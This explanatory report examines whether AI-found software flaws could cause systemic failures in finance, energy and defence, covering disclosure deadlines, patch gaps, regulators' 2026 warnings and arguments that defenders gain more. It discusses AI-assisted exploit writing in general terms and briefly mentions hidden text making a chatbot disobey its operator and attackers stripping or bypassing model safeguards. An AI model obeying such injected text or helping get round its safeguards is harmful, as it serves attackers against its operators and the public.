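# Systemic risk from AI-discovered software vulnerabilities in defence, cybersecurity, energy and financial markets

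## What software flaws are and when their effects are systemic

AI models can now find defects in software that much of the economy runs on, and can often write programs that exploit them. The question is whether this could disable whole sectors, including defence, energy, financial markets and the cybersecurity industry, or mainly adds to the break-ins that single organisations already suffer and survive.

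### From a mistake in the code to an attack

Programmers build most software partly out of libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for common jobs such as opening an image. Many libraries are open source, which means anyone may read and use the code, and the maintainers who look after them are often volunteers. For example, a maintainer of a library that unpacks compressed files might add support for a new file format in 2019 and make a small mistake. Files in this format begin with a number that gives the size of their contents, and the new code sets aside that much memory without checking that the number is correct. This works for ordinary files, but if someone creates a file that states too small a size, the contents overflow into memory that the program needs for something else, and that person can influence what the program does next.

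The mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a defect that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids. Nobody notices it for seven years. Meanwhile, other developers build the library into their products, and by 2026 there are copies in the email program on an office worker's laptop, a bank's payment server and a computer that collects readings at an electricity substation. The library has become a shared dependency, meaning software or a service that many organisations rely on, so one defect can now harm all of them.

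Automated searches for software flaws are decades old. Fuzzing, for instance, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Late in 2026 a security researcher runs a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, over the library's code. The model reports a suspected flaw, which may not be real. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, call this a "candidate report" and distinguish it from an "accepted vulnerability", which the maintainers have confirmed as a security problem. They complain that much of the public debate counts both as "bugs".

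A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists because the software's maker does not yet know of it. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a black market in zero-days alongside a legal trade in which firms pay researchers to report flaws so that the firms can repair them.

The researcher in this story follows the usual practice of privately sending the maintainers a technical description of the flaw and a deadline. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, long gave notice that it would publish its report after 90 days if no fix had reached users by then, though no law required this. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, describes the window in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities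 from a financial stability perspective* (2026) as standard but not mandatory, and often as long as 90 days for more severe flaws. The window gives maintainers time to repair the software before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline discourages delay.

On day 47 the maintainers release a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The flaw also receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, usually with a severity score from 0 to 10. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the highest scores go to flaws that would do great harm and that an attacker can use with little effort and without privileged access. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. The invented flaw could well be critical, since a doctored file can arrive by email and may give the attacker control of the whole machine. The catalogue gained about seven critical entries a day in 2018–21,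 ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 in the weeks after 1 April 2026, though Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the count also grows with the software industry and with the number of people looking for flaws. Silvanovich (2026) of Project Zero points out in *Policy and Disclosure* that a flaw's severity affects the harm to users but not whether attackers discover it.

The researcher's full technical account comes out separately, and its timing is changing. Until November 2026, Project Zero published details 30 days after a patch if the patch arrived within the 90 days. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* works through this case, in which a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. Under the fixed interval that Silvanovich announced, details now appear 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The interval drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. At 30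 days, a patch on day 47 would arrive 17 days after the details were published. The shorter intervals are meant to push makers to work faster.

The AI company Anthropic is moving sooner. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a disclosure deadline of 30 days for high and critical flaws reported from 1 January 2027 and 45 days for the rest, and allows longer by agreement where software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure. Both organisations argue that when one model can find a flaw, another party may soon find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* (2026) quotes one critic of the shorter deadlines, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects that maintainers will "burn out and give up".

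The patch repaired the library, but the laptop, the payment server and the substation computer still contain the flaw until their makers build the repaired version into their own updates and customers install them. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, found that the delay in getting fixes from the maker of a component to the makers of finished products lengthens a flaw's life considerably, and stressed that nothing changes for the end user until the update is on the device. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation by the user the "patch gap".

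Attackers can use that gap because the patch helps them find the flaw. By comparing the old code with the new, they see what the maintainers changed, which the ESRB notes narrows the search a great deal. They can then write an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. The time to exploit, the interval between a vulnerability's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack, has been shrinking as AI models take over this work.

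A full attack takes more than an exploit. The doctored file gives the attacker one laptop. To halt the bank's payments, the attacker would have to collect passwords, move to other machines, gain wider rights on them and stay unnoticed, and any of these steps can fail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, that would take a human operator an estimated 20 hours. A bare defect is also worth far less than working access to a target. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 price list that offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days, and they read such sums as payment for exclusive, working access to a hardened target.

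A flaw in Log4j, an open-source library that programs use to keep records of their own activity, followed much of this path. According to CBS News, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the foundation that maintains the library in late November 2021, and it became public the following month. Many owners could not tell whether they had the library because, as MeriTalk reported, nobody had a comprehensive list of the products that contained it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The official US review, as Cybersecurity Dive summarised it, found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than experts predicted, but expected it to persist for years or even decades.

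### Why installation is slow, and slowest in operational technology

The office worker's laptop installs its update overnight. The bank's payment server is harder to patch because it has to run around the clock and a patch may require a restart. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists other reasons for delay: the organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch first, or update other programs that exchange data with the patched one. Some manufacturers require testing and certification before any change, and an owner who makes changes without them may lose the warranty and future support.

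A bank that installs a patch immediately gives attackers little time to exploit the flaw, but the patch may break the bank's own systems. Testing the patch for three weeks first avoids some breakdowns but leaves the flaw open in the meantime, and tests can miss problems. Souppaya and Scarfone favour patching, arguing that an organisation can largely control a disruption from a patch but can hardly control one from an attack. The ESRB gives more weight to the risks of haste. Financial regulation requires structured testing and risk assessment before changes, and frequent, hurried patching of critical systems makes accidental outages more likely.

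Organisations therefore rank their vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood of exploitation and probable effect, and repair the worst first. Known vulnerabilities that an organisation has not yet repaired form its backlog. Leaving the less serious ones for later is usually reasonable, but the ESRB points out that an attacker may be able to combine several of them into a serious flaw.

The wait is even longer at the substation. The substation's computer is operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as turbines and substations. Office IT means the laptops, servers and printers of an ordinary workplace or data centre. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, sets out how OT and office IT typically differ.

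| | Office IT | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| First concern | Confidentiality and integrity of data | Human safety, then the physical process |
| Restarting a machine | Acceptable | Often unacceptable; operators plan outages days or weeks ahead |
| Changing software | Prompt, often automatic | Thorough testing, then gradual installation, usually by the vendor |
| Support | Many possible arrangements | Usually a single vendor |
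| Lifetime | 3–5 years | 10–15 years, sometimes more than 20 |
| Location | Local and easy to reach | Sometimes remote and hard to reach |

The long lifetimes matter most for the invented flaw. If the substation computer dates from 2010, its vendor may no longer issue patches, and the flaw will then remain for as long as the machine is in use. The operator can still make the flaw harder to reach by switching off the function that unpacks files, or by segmentation, which means dividing networks so that a break-in at one point cannot easily reach the rest. But NIST warns that operators increasingly connect OT to office networks, and that physical separation alone no longer gives enough protection.

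### Systematic and systemic risk

Attackers could also use the flaw against banks. So far, most cyber incidents in finance have harmed one institution without affecting the wider system. The ESRB calls the risk systematic when attackers hit many institutions independently, and systemic when the attacks together do enough harm to impair the financial system's ability to function.

If forty banks suffer break-ins through the compressed-file library over a year, and each restores its services within a day, the risk is systematic. Costs rise across the industry, but people can still pay and get paid. If the same forty banks lose their payment servers on one morning, the remaining banks may be unable to take over their work, and the problem becomes systemic. A single break-in could be enough if it disabled a financial market infrastructure, one of the payment, clearing and settlement systems through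 which all financial firms deal with each other. The ESRB considers such infrastructures especially exposed to systemic stress because they are harder to replace than any one bank.

Whether an attack has systemic effects therefore depends on how much disruption the system can absorb, not on the number of victims alone. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, foreign intelligence services establish themselves inside most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks lose secrets and competitive advantage, which is serious, but the financial system keeps operating and payments continue. The ESRB puts no figure on how much disruption the system can absorb. It depends partly on public confidence, since customers who see repeated outages may move their money even when each outage is short.

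The same test works outside finance. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads or strikes widely enough to stop a whole sector or economy from functioning. An electricity company that loses the readings from one substation has a local fault if the rest of the grid can carry on without them. If the computers at many substations failed at once and operators could not keep a region supplied, the failure would be systemic, even though the flaw in each machine was the same small mistake from 2019.

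### Which flaws are at issue

This report is about flaws that people find with AI's help in ordinary software, such as operating systems, browsers, libraries and industrial control programs. The software need not contain any AI, and the invented library contains none. AI systems also have their own weaknesses, such as when hidden text in a document leads a chatbot to disobey its operator, but those are a separate subject.

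Software flaws are also only one way into an organisation. In Verizon's 2025 figures, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, by abusing login credentials in 22% and by phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) in 16%. An attacker who can buy a working password may not need a zero-day, even if AI makes one much easier to find.

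## The argument that AI makes software flaws a systemic risk

During 2026 several official bodies argued that finance's record of mostly local cyberattacks has become a poor guide to the future, because AI lets attackers find and use flaws in widely shared software much faster than before. The ESRB, the Bank of England and staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have made the argument at greatest length. Their versions differ in detail but rest on roughly the same premises:

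1. Frontier models make it fast and cheap to find flaws and to write exploits for them.
2. Many organisations run the same software or rely on the same suppliers.
3. Defenders repair flaws more slowly than attackers can now exploit them.
4. Organisations and whole sectors depend on each other, so a failure in one can disrupt others.
5. Therefore simultaneous failures become more likely, and so does a disruption too large for the system to absorb.

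The conclusion is comparative. Simultaneous failures could become several times more likely and still be rare.

### What each premise supports

Complex attacks used to take rare skills, a lot of time and good coordination. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note by IMF staff, that AI lowers these barriers. Models can also work on old or specialised code in programming languages that few human attackers know, so obscurity protects a system less than it did. The ESRB expects that groups that could never have mounted an advanced attack on a bank will be able to do so on a fairly small budget. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, Britain's main financial authorities, claimed in a joint statement that current models can already do more than a skilled practitioner could, and at lower cost.

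On this view, developers only delay the risk by keeping their best models private. Claude Mythos Preview set off many of the 2026 warnings. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to break into software, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The ESRB infers that other developers will soon have models with the same ability, and that a model trained specifically to look for weaknesses could be even more capable.

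Adrian and colleagues also cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that the average time intruders took to move from the first machine to others fell to 29 minutes. But they add in a footnote that the vast majority of the detected attacks involved no malicious software and went through authorised pathways. The figures are therefore better evidence of faster intrusions than of more exploitation of software flaws.

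If models could find flaws but not reliably exploit them, attackers would gain little, and the prediction of simultaneous attacks would fail. Defenders would still have to repair the flaws, though. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the governor of the Bank of England argues that this work could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). More hurried patches would cause more accidental outages, which could spread through interconnected systems. If models could neither find nor exploit flaws well, AI would add nothing to the danger that shared software already posed at the time of Log4j.

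The premise about shared software covers two situations that Adrian and colleagues distinguish. Two banks that run the same operating system on their own machines share a technology, and an attacker with a suitable exploit can go after both. If the banks also rent computing from the same cloud company, they share a provider, and an outage there stops both even if nobody attacks either bank. The provider might cause the outage itself. The trade body UK Finance, summarising a Bank of England report from July, says a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

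According to the ESRB, the reach of such a failure depends on the market share of the provider or library. Supervisors cannot always determine this share. EU law requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but some firms are exempt, and the register may omit open-source components and the suppliers' own suppliers.

If every organisation ran different software, an attacker would need a new exploit for each. AI could make each exploit easier to develop, so separate attacks on many institutions might still increase, but a single flaw could not let an attacker into many banks at once. An attacker could also still target a single irreplaceable payment system, since that requires no shared flaw. The assumption that every organisation runs different software is only partly true of finance today. In its blog post *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence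 Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), the IMF accepts that closed, industry-specific financial software is harder to target than open-source code, but expects this protection to erode quickly as capable models spread and leak.

The ESRB worries about "unpatchable time windows", in which an organisation would have to test and install a patch faster than attackers can use the patch to work out an exploit. It thinks defenders will gain less from AI than attackers at first, because the constraints that already slow their patching remain. The Bulgarian broadcaster Nova reported in *ЕЦБ предупреди, че изкуственият интелект увеличава опасността от мащабни кибератаки* (2026) that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), also expects criminals to have a temporary advantage, because financial firms face higher costs and more restrictions when they use AI for defence.

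If repair kept pace with attack, easier discovery would make software safer, because defenders would remove old flaws before anyone could use them. The ESRB expects something like this in the long run, when the models will probably be more valuable for defence than for attack. Its warning is therefore about the period before then, which it describes only as the "short to medium term".

The last premise is that the first failures can spread to other firms and sectors. In a May 2026 speech that the Bank of England published, Oakes described how an outage at one firm can leave others short of cash because payments do not arrive, firms cannot hand over the assets they have pledged as security, and nervous customers withdraw money. Bailey extends the chain to energy and telecoms, without which finance cannot operate. If sectors did not depend on each other, a flaw in shared software could still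 stop many banks at once, which would be a systemic event for finance. But the damage would stay within finance, and the banks would have working electricity and telephone networks to help them recover.

### Why the authorities doubt that firms can protect themselves

For Adrian and colleagues, the main danger lies in scale, and new kinds of attack matter much less. Attackers would still exploit flaws, steal passwords and move through networks as they do now, but they could do so against many more targets in the same few days. This is why the authors consider existing defences relevant and yet insufficient. They identify five structural vulnerabilities:

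- AI's cyber capabilities serve attackers as well as defenders, and increasingly work without a human in charge.
- Finance relies on common software and on a small number of large AI and cloud companies.
- Supervisors have gaps in their oversight of outside suppliers, of firms' ability to withstand disruption, and of cyber risks specific to AI.
- Emerging and developing economies may fall further behind in defence.
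- Frontier AI is becoming harder to govern safely, as models outgrow the available tests and monitoring tools.

Poorer countries run much of the same global software as rich ones but often have less money and fewer specialists to patch it. They also buy more custom-made programs from small vendors, who tend to be slow to issue patches, although AI has so far been less effective against custom software. Supervisors, meanwhile, can no longer use Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, to tell how much stronger the next model is, because Mythos has already scored 100% on it.

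The paper also gives an economic reason for governments to step in. A firm may have less incentive to spend on security than would be best for society. For example, a bank that saves money on security bears its own losses after a break-in, but not all the losses of the firms that were waiting for its payments.

The ESRB is more pessimistic, describing a structural increase in systemic cyber risk for which "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists". A bank can patch its own servers but not a library that someone else maintains or a cloud service it rents, so the ESRB wants AI companies, software makers, security firms, open-source maintainers, financial institutions and authorities to act together. Europe has a further difficulty because nearly all the leading AI companies are in the United States or China. The ESRB reported in July that Anthropic had withdrawn European institutions'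 access to its latest models, citing US export controls.

The sentence about mitigation is modest if taken literally, because few serious risks have a fully effective remedy. The ESRB's claim that attackers will have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term is much stronger. It rests mainly on test results and on what the models can "reportedly" do, and the ESRB acknowledges that data on their real-world use are limited.

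Because the authorities assume that some attacks will succeed, much of their advice is about limiting the damage. The IMF recommends controls that stop a break-in from spreading, and calls them costly but among the most effective tools. Bailey writes that the Bank of England is considering whether to raise its expectations for the systems behind critical services, for example by expecting a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum level of service while the normal one is down.

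### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB illustrates its argument with three hypothetical scenarios, to which it assigns no likelihood.

| Scenario | Attackers | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion of trust | Organised criminals and state-affiliated groups in search of money | Smaller banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto companies | Local losses and some bankruptcies; customers move money to larger banks |
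| Intelligence gathering | Highly capable states and their intelligence services | Large EU banks and financial authorities | Stolen secrets and lost competitiveness; the system keeps operating |
| Coordinated disruption | Second-tier cyber powers and affiliated groups | Financial market infrastructures and the most important institutions | Severe, systemic disruption of financial services |

In the story about criminals, AI models, possibly limited versions of frontier ones, go on sale on the dark web. Most of the banks the criminals attack suffer only minor losses, but authorities have to put one into resolution, an orderly procedure for failing banks. Several crypto companies lose huge amounts of data, and some go bankrupt. Customers of small banks then lose confidence and move their deposits to large ones. Rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which drives out more money. This loss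 of confidence harms the small banks more than the thefts do.

The espionage scenario depends on nobody recognising the intrusions. Large banks detect anomalies but generally attribute them to noise in their systems. Several central banks see more sophisticated attacks but remain convinced that nobody has breached their own networks.

Only the coordinated disruption scenario ends in systemic failure, and only after several things go wrong. A state obtains a working frontier model. Foreign intelligence services learn of this but wrongly conclude that the state will attack the defence industry, the energy sector and water plants. It instead looks for flaws in Europe's payment, clearing and settlement systems and gains footholds there. EU institutions have no comparable model for their defence. Fearing that the model will soon leak, the attackers strike early, start a disinformation campaign,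 and then leak the model themselves so that criminals and activists can join in. These systems' backup arrangements cannot handle all of this at once.

None of the three scenarios depends on a single flaw in a widely used library. The systemic scenario describes a deliberate campaign against a few irreplaceable institutions, so it illustrates attacks that need few resources and slow repair better than it illustrates shared software. The ESRB calls the scenarios simplified and exploratory. They describe how a disaster could happen but give no reason to think one is probable.

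### The warnings from April to December 2026

Authorities were worried about cyberattacks on finance well before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. The ESRB published a report on systemic cyber risk in 2020, and the IMF gave the subject a chapter in its main financial stability report in April 2024. Warnings became much more frequent after the Mythos announcement. Ten days after it, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported a complaint by Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, that the government was not using its powers over the financial system's key technology suppliers.

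In its blog post of 7 May, the IMF described cyber risk as increasingly a matter of "correlated failures" that could disrupt payments and confidence across the system. The British authorities issued their joint statement on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). The IMF staff note followed on 30 June. In July the ESRB issued its report, and the Bank of England warned of "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational vulnerabilities", as quoted in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

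At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a warning about AI from its chair, Andrew Bailey, in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. The G20 governments created the FSB after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* describes the focus on AI as a departure from his two previous letters. He told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", and to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them from scratch on empty machines. He also saw "significant opportunities" for cyber defence (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

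Press reports may have slightly overstated the letter's warning. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* and Seers, writing for Reuters, both took Bailey to mean that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the global financial system. In the Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary, the phrase directly follows a sentence about the growing abilities of frontier models, so he may have been ranking cyber risk first only among the dangers of AI. The Record also reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

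*When machines attack*, a September paper from the Bank for International Settlements, is calmer in tone. It finds that authorities are mostly strengthening existing rules rather than writing new ones for AI, and concludes that the foundations of cyber resilience have not changed, although firms need to carry out established practices much faster.

The warnings continued into the winter. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause 'bubble' to burst* reported a speech in Zurich in which Bailey called for more extensive testing of models before and after release. On 16 November Vujčić said that a serious incident at one technology provider could disrupt many institutions at once. A week later Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, argued that an attack on even a relatively small firm could set off a systemic event. Cyprus Mail's *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten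 global financial stability* (2026) cites his figure of around 800 publicly disclosed attacks worldwide in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022. Much of that growth came before the models that prompted the 2026 warnings, so it cannot be evidence of those models' effect.

By early December, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, had also warned of complex attacks on critical infrastructure. Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026) reported this warning alongside a figure from the European Banking Authority, which had received nearly 5,500 reports of serious IT incidents from financial firms between January 2025 and September 2026. The newspaper cautioned that these include many kinds of IT failure and that AI did not cause them all.

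The many warnings in these nine months reflect broad agreement to some extent, but they are not independent evidence. Bailey signed two of the most prominent letters, and the IMF staff, the ESRB and the Bank of England all draw on the same few sources about what models can do, chiefly Anthropic's own claims and the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

### Warnings outside finance

The full argument, from shared software to simultaneous failure, has come mainly from financial authorities, probably because their job already includes looking for risks to a whole system. Security agencies have issued equally urgent warnings, but have addressed them to individual organisations.

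The clearest example is *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement issued on 22 June by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They expect attack and defence to change on a timeline that "is not years, it is months". They urge leaders to disconnect systems that need not be exposed, replace unsupported ones, patch faster and rehearse their response to a break-in. They single out delays in patching "operational systems with long update cycles", a description that fits the substation computer. The agencies thus support the premises about cheap attacks and slow repair, but they do not discuss what happens if the same flaw hits many organisations at once. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to organisations across Canada.

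In energy, a representative of the American Public Power Association, a US group for community-owned utilities, told S&P Global in July that patches and other countermeasures must now arrive as quickly as frontier models can find flaws. In the autumn, according to LBC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of AI-boosted attacks on critical national infrastructure within two years. NERC, North America's grid reliability body, also raised concerns about AI in 2026, but its alert of 4 May was about electricity demand. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), carried the highest of NERC's three alert levels and required grid companies to act on the risks that large computing facilities pose to the power system.

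American defence officials accept much of the same diagnosis but sound considerably more optimistic. The Pentagon's cyber policy chief spoke of a "huge opportunity", as DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos* reported, and told the same audience that patching at human speed would no longer be acceptable, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the flaws had always existed and that AI lets defenders find and patch them faster but also lets attackers exploit them faster. His department was by then using Mythos to look for flaws in government systems while planning to phase out Anthropic's products, according to Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber model* (2026).

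Commentators in Small Wars Journal (2026) take a darker view, closer to the financial authorities' argument. They imagine an adversary who uses AI to find the weakest of the armed forces' many contractors and goes through them to reach more sensitive systems long before any fighting starts. In this scenario, maintenance records become unreliable, software updates cause instability, and equipment seems to work until soldiers need it under real conditions.

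## The arguments that defenders will gain more or that the danger is overstated

The official warnings accept that AI will help defenders too. Some software makers and security researchers go much further and expect a short period of danger followed by a lasting advantage for defence. Others doubt that the danger was ever as large as the warnings suggest. The optimists' forecast depends on models being about as good at finding flaws as Anthropic claims, because otherwise defenders could not remove the existing ones, whereas many of the sceptics suspect that Anthropic exaggerates.

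### Why defenders might win in the end

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, makes the most confident case for defenders. In April 2026 it released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had helped to find. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

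Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that a browser contained too much code for its makers to check thoroughly, whereas an attacker needed only one mistake. Mozilla therefore did not expect to eliminate exploits, but tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even they would hesitate to use one up on a minor target. Fuzzing and similar tools found many flaws but covered some code poorly, so experts mostly had to find the rest by reading the code and reasoning about it. An attacker could pay for months of this work to find a single flaw, but Mozilla could not pay for it across the whole browser.

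If a model can cheaply review code as an expert would, attackers and defenders can both use it to search for flaws. Mozilla thinks attackers lose more from this, because their advantage came from flaws that people could find and machines could not.

The owner of the code can also search a new version before release, so that attackers never see the flaws it removes. It only has to understand a flaw well enough to repair it, while an attacker still has to build a reliable exploit and complete the remaining steps of the attack. Pesoli and colleagues point out that defenders need exploits mainly to show that a flaw is serious enough to repair quickly.

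Some repairs permanently remove a whole class of flaws. Developers could rewrite the invented compressed-file library in a memory-safe language, which is designed to stop a program from writing outside the memory it has set aside. That would rule out the 2019 mistake and others like it. Mozilla uses such a language, Rust, for some of Firefox, but says it cannot halt all other work to rewrite decades of older code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists this kind of rewriting among the defensive tasks that models can now take on.

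The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla, provided that defenders can patch vulnerabilities and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox is close to the best case for defence because Mozilla has its own security team, controls the code and can send updates straight to users. It is a poor guide to old industrial software such as the substation computer from 2010, which may not meet Schneier's condition at all.

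Aldasoro and colleagues think costs may still favour attackers, because a defender must protect every system continuously, while an attacker needs only one way in. Mozilla would answer that cheap search for flaws removes this disadvantage. That is plausible for a single program, but a bank runs many programs from many suppliers, and removing the flaws from one does not fix the others.

### Whether software can run out of flaws

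Mozilla's case depends on its claim that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Researchers have disputed this for two decades.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla examined the usual justification for hunting flaws, which is that every repair leaves fewer for criminals to discover. If so, flaws should become harder to find as a program ages, and reports of them should decline. Rescorla did not detect a decline and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods, in which case finding and patching flaws might bring little or no improvement. This does not show that there was no decline.

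Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, reached a more hopeful result: flaws were running out in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. A year later, Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data and still found a decline, but it began later in the system's life and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. Frontier models have since found a long-standing flaw in OpenBSD that two more decades of searching had missed.

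The dispute has large practical consequences because the same number of repairs does much less to disarm attackers when flaws are numerous. Suppose a library contains 20 flaws and its maintainers repair 15 of them. If an attacker secretly knows of one of the 20, picked at random, there is a 75% chance that the repairs will remove it. If the attacker knows of three, there is about a 40% chance that the repairs will remove them all. But if the library contains 2,000 flaws, the same 15 repairs have less than a 1% chance of removing any particular flaw the attacker knows of.

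Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, applied this reasoning to whether US intelligence agencies should keep flaws secret or report them for repair. Each repair deprives criminals and foreign states of a means of attack if flaws are sparse, but makes little difference if they are plentiful, because different parties will mostly find different ones. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, but that some are much easier to find than others and that people searching at about the same time often find the same ones. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. The calculation above assumes random searches, so it understates the value of repairing the flaws that others are most likely to find next.

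The security writer Dan Geer believed software flaws were scarce enough that the US government could buy all those on the market and have them repaired. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues the opposite, that any modern software in use always contains more flaws. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) takes a middle position, that researchers can clear the flaws from a heavily studied project such as the Chrome browser, but that the world contains an enormous amount of other code, and programmers keep adding new flaws as they change it.

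If attackers and defenders use similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so defenders who search first will remove more of the flaws attackers would have found. But a later and stronger model might find flaws that the defenders' model missed. Mozilla doubts that this will matter much for Firefox. Mythos found nothing in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found, and Mozilla argues that people can reason about the whole browser because people designed it in separate, comprehensible parts.

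Even if a program has a finite number of flaws, its makers can eliminate them only by removing them faster than new code adds them. If a program has 600 undiscovered flaws and its makers remove 50 a month while adding 20, they will finish in 20 months, but if they add 50 a month, they will never finish. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote that AI-written code could outgrow human comprehension and become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that the first AI coding assistants may have contributed to an earlier rise in published critical flaws, although they name other causes too. They leave open whether the recent jump in Firefox repairs will last or fade as the flaws run out. If repairs decline even though better models are searching just as thoroughly, that would be good evidence for Mozilla's view.

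On present evidence, Errata Security's position seems the most plausible. It is also fairly encouraging about systemic risk, because shared software poses the greatest danger when it is most widely used, and that is also when a thorough search protects the most people. However, widely used software is not always closely studied, and volunteers may maintain a library that every bank runs.

### Early access for defenders

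If defenders can remove most of the vulnerabilities a given model can find, it matters a great deal who uses the model first. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing together with Mythos in April. It kept Mythos from the general public and gave it to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Volunteer maintainers need time and money to review reports as well as a model that produces them, so the donations may matter more to them than the amount suggests.

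On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries, including more from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members supply software to others, so the programme protects far more organisations than those that join it. But it has only about 200 members, while Anthropic thinks "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. The company wanted to release the model's abilities more widely but said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

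OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The ESRB says both programmes give selected technology and security companies, financial institutions and governments controlled access so that they can find and repair flaws in critical software. IMF staff quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) see a difference in emphasis. They describe OpenAI's restricted cyber model as an attempt to equip more defenders more quickly, on the assumption that attacks will grow anyway.

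Nobody knows how long the head start will last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. On that estimate, counting from April, an open model as capable as Mythos would appear between August and December 2026. The Bank adds that open models could become dangerous before they catch up, because they are cheaper to run and users can often remove their safeguards easily. Attackers might also get hold of a closed model by stealing it, taking over a customer's account or bypassing its safeguards.

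Many defenders lacked access for part of this period. According to the ESRB, the developers first gave access mainly to US institutions, then to institutions in a few other countries, none of them in the EU. They later added some EU institutions, though not from every member state. Kutler and Weldon report that British banks were still working out their access at the end of May, and that American banks of all sizes had also raised concerns about access with the Federal Reserve.

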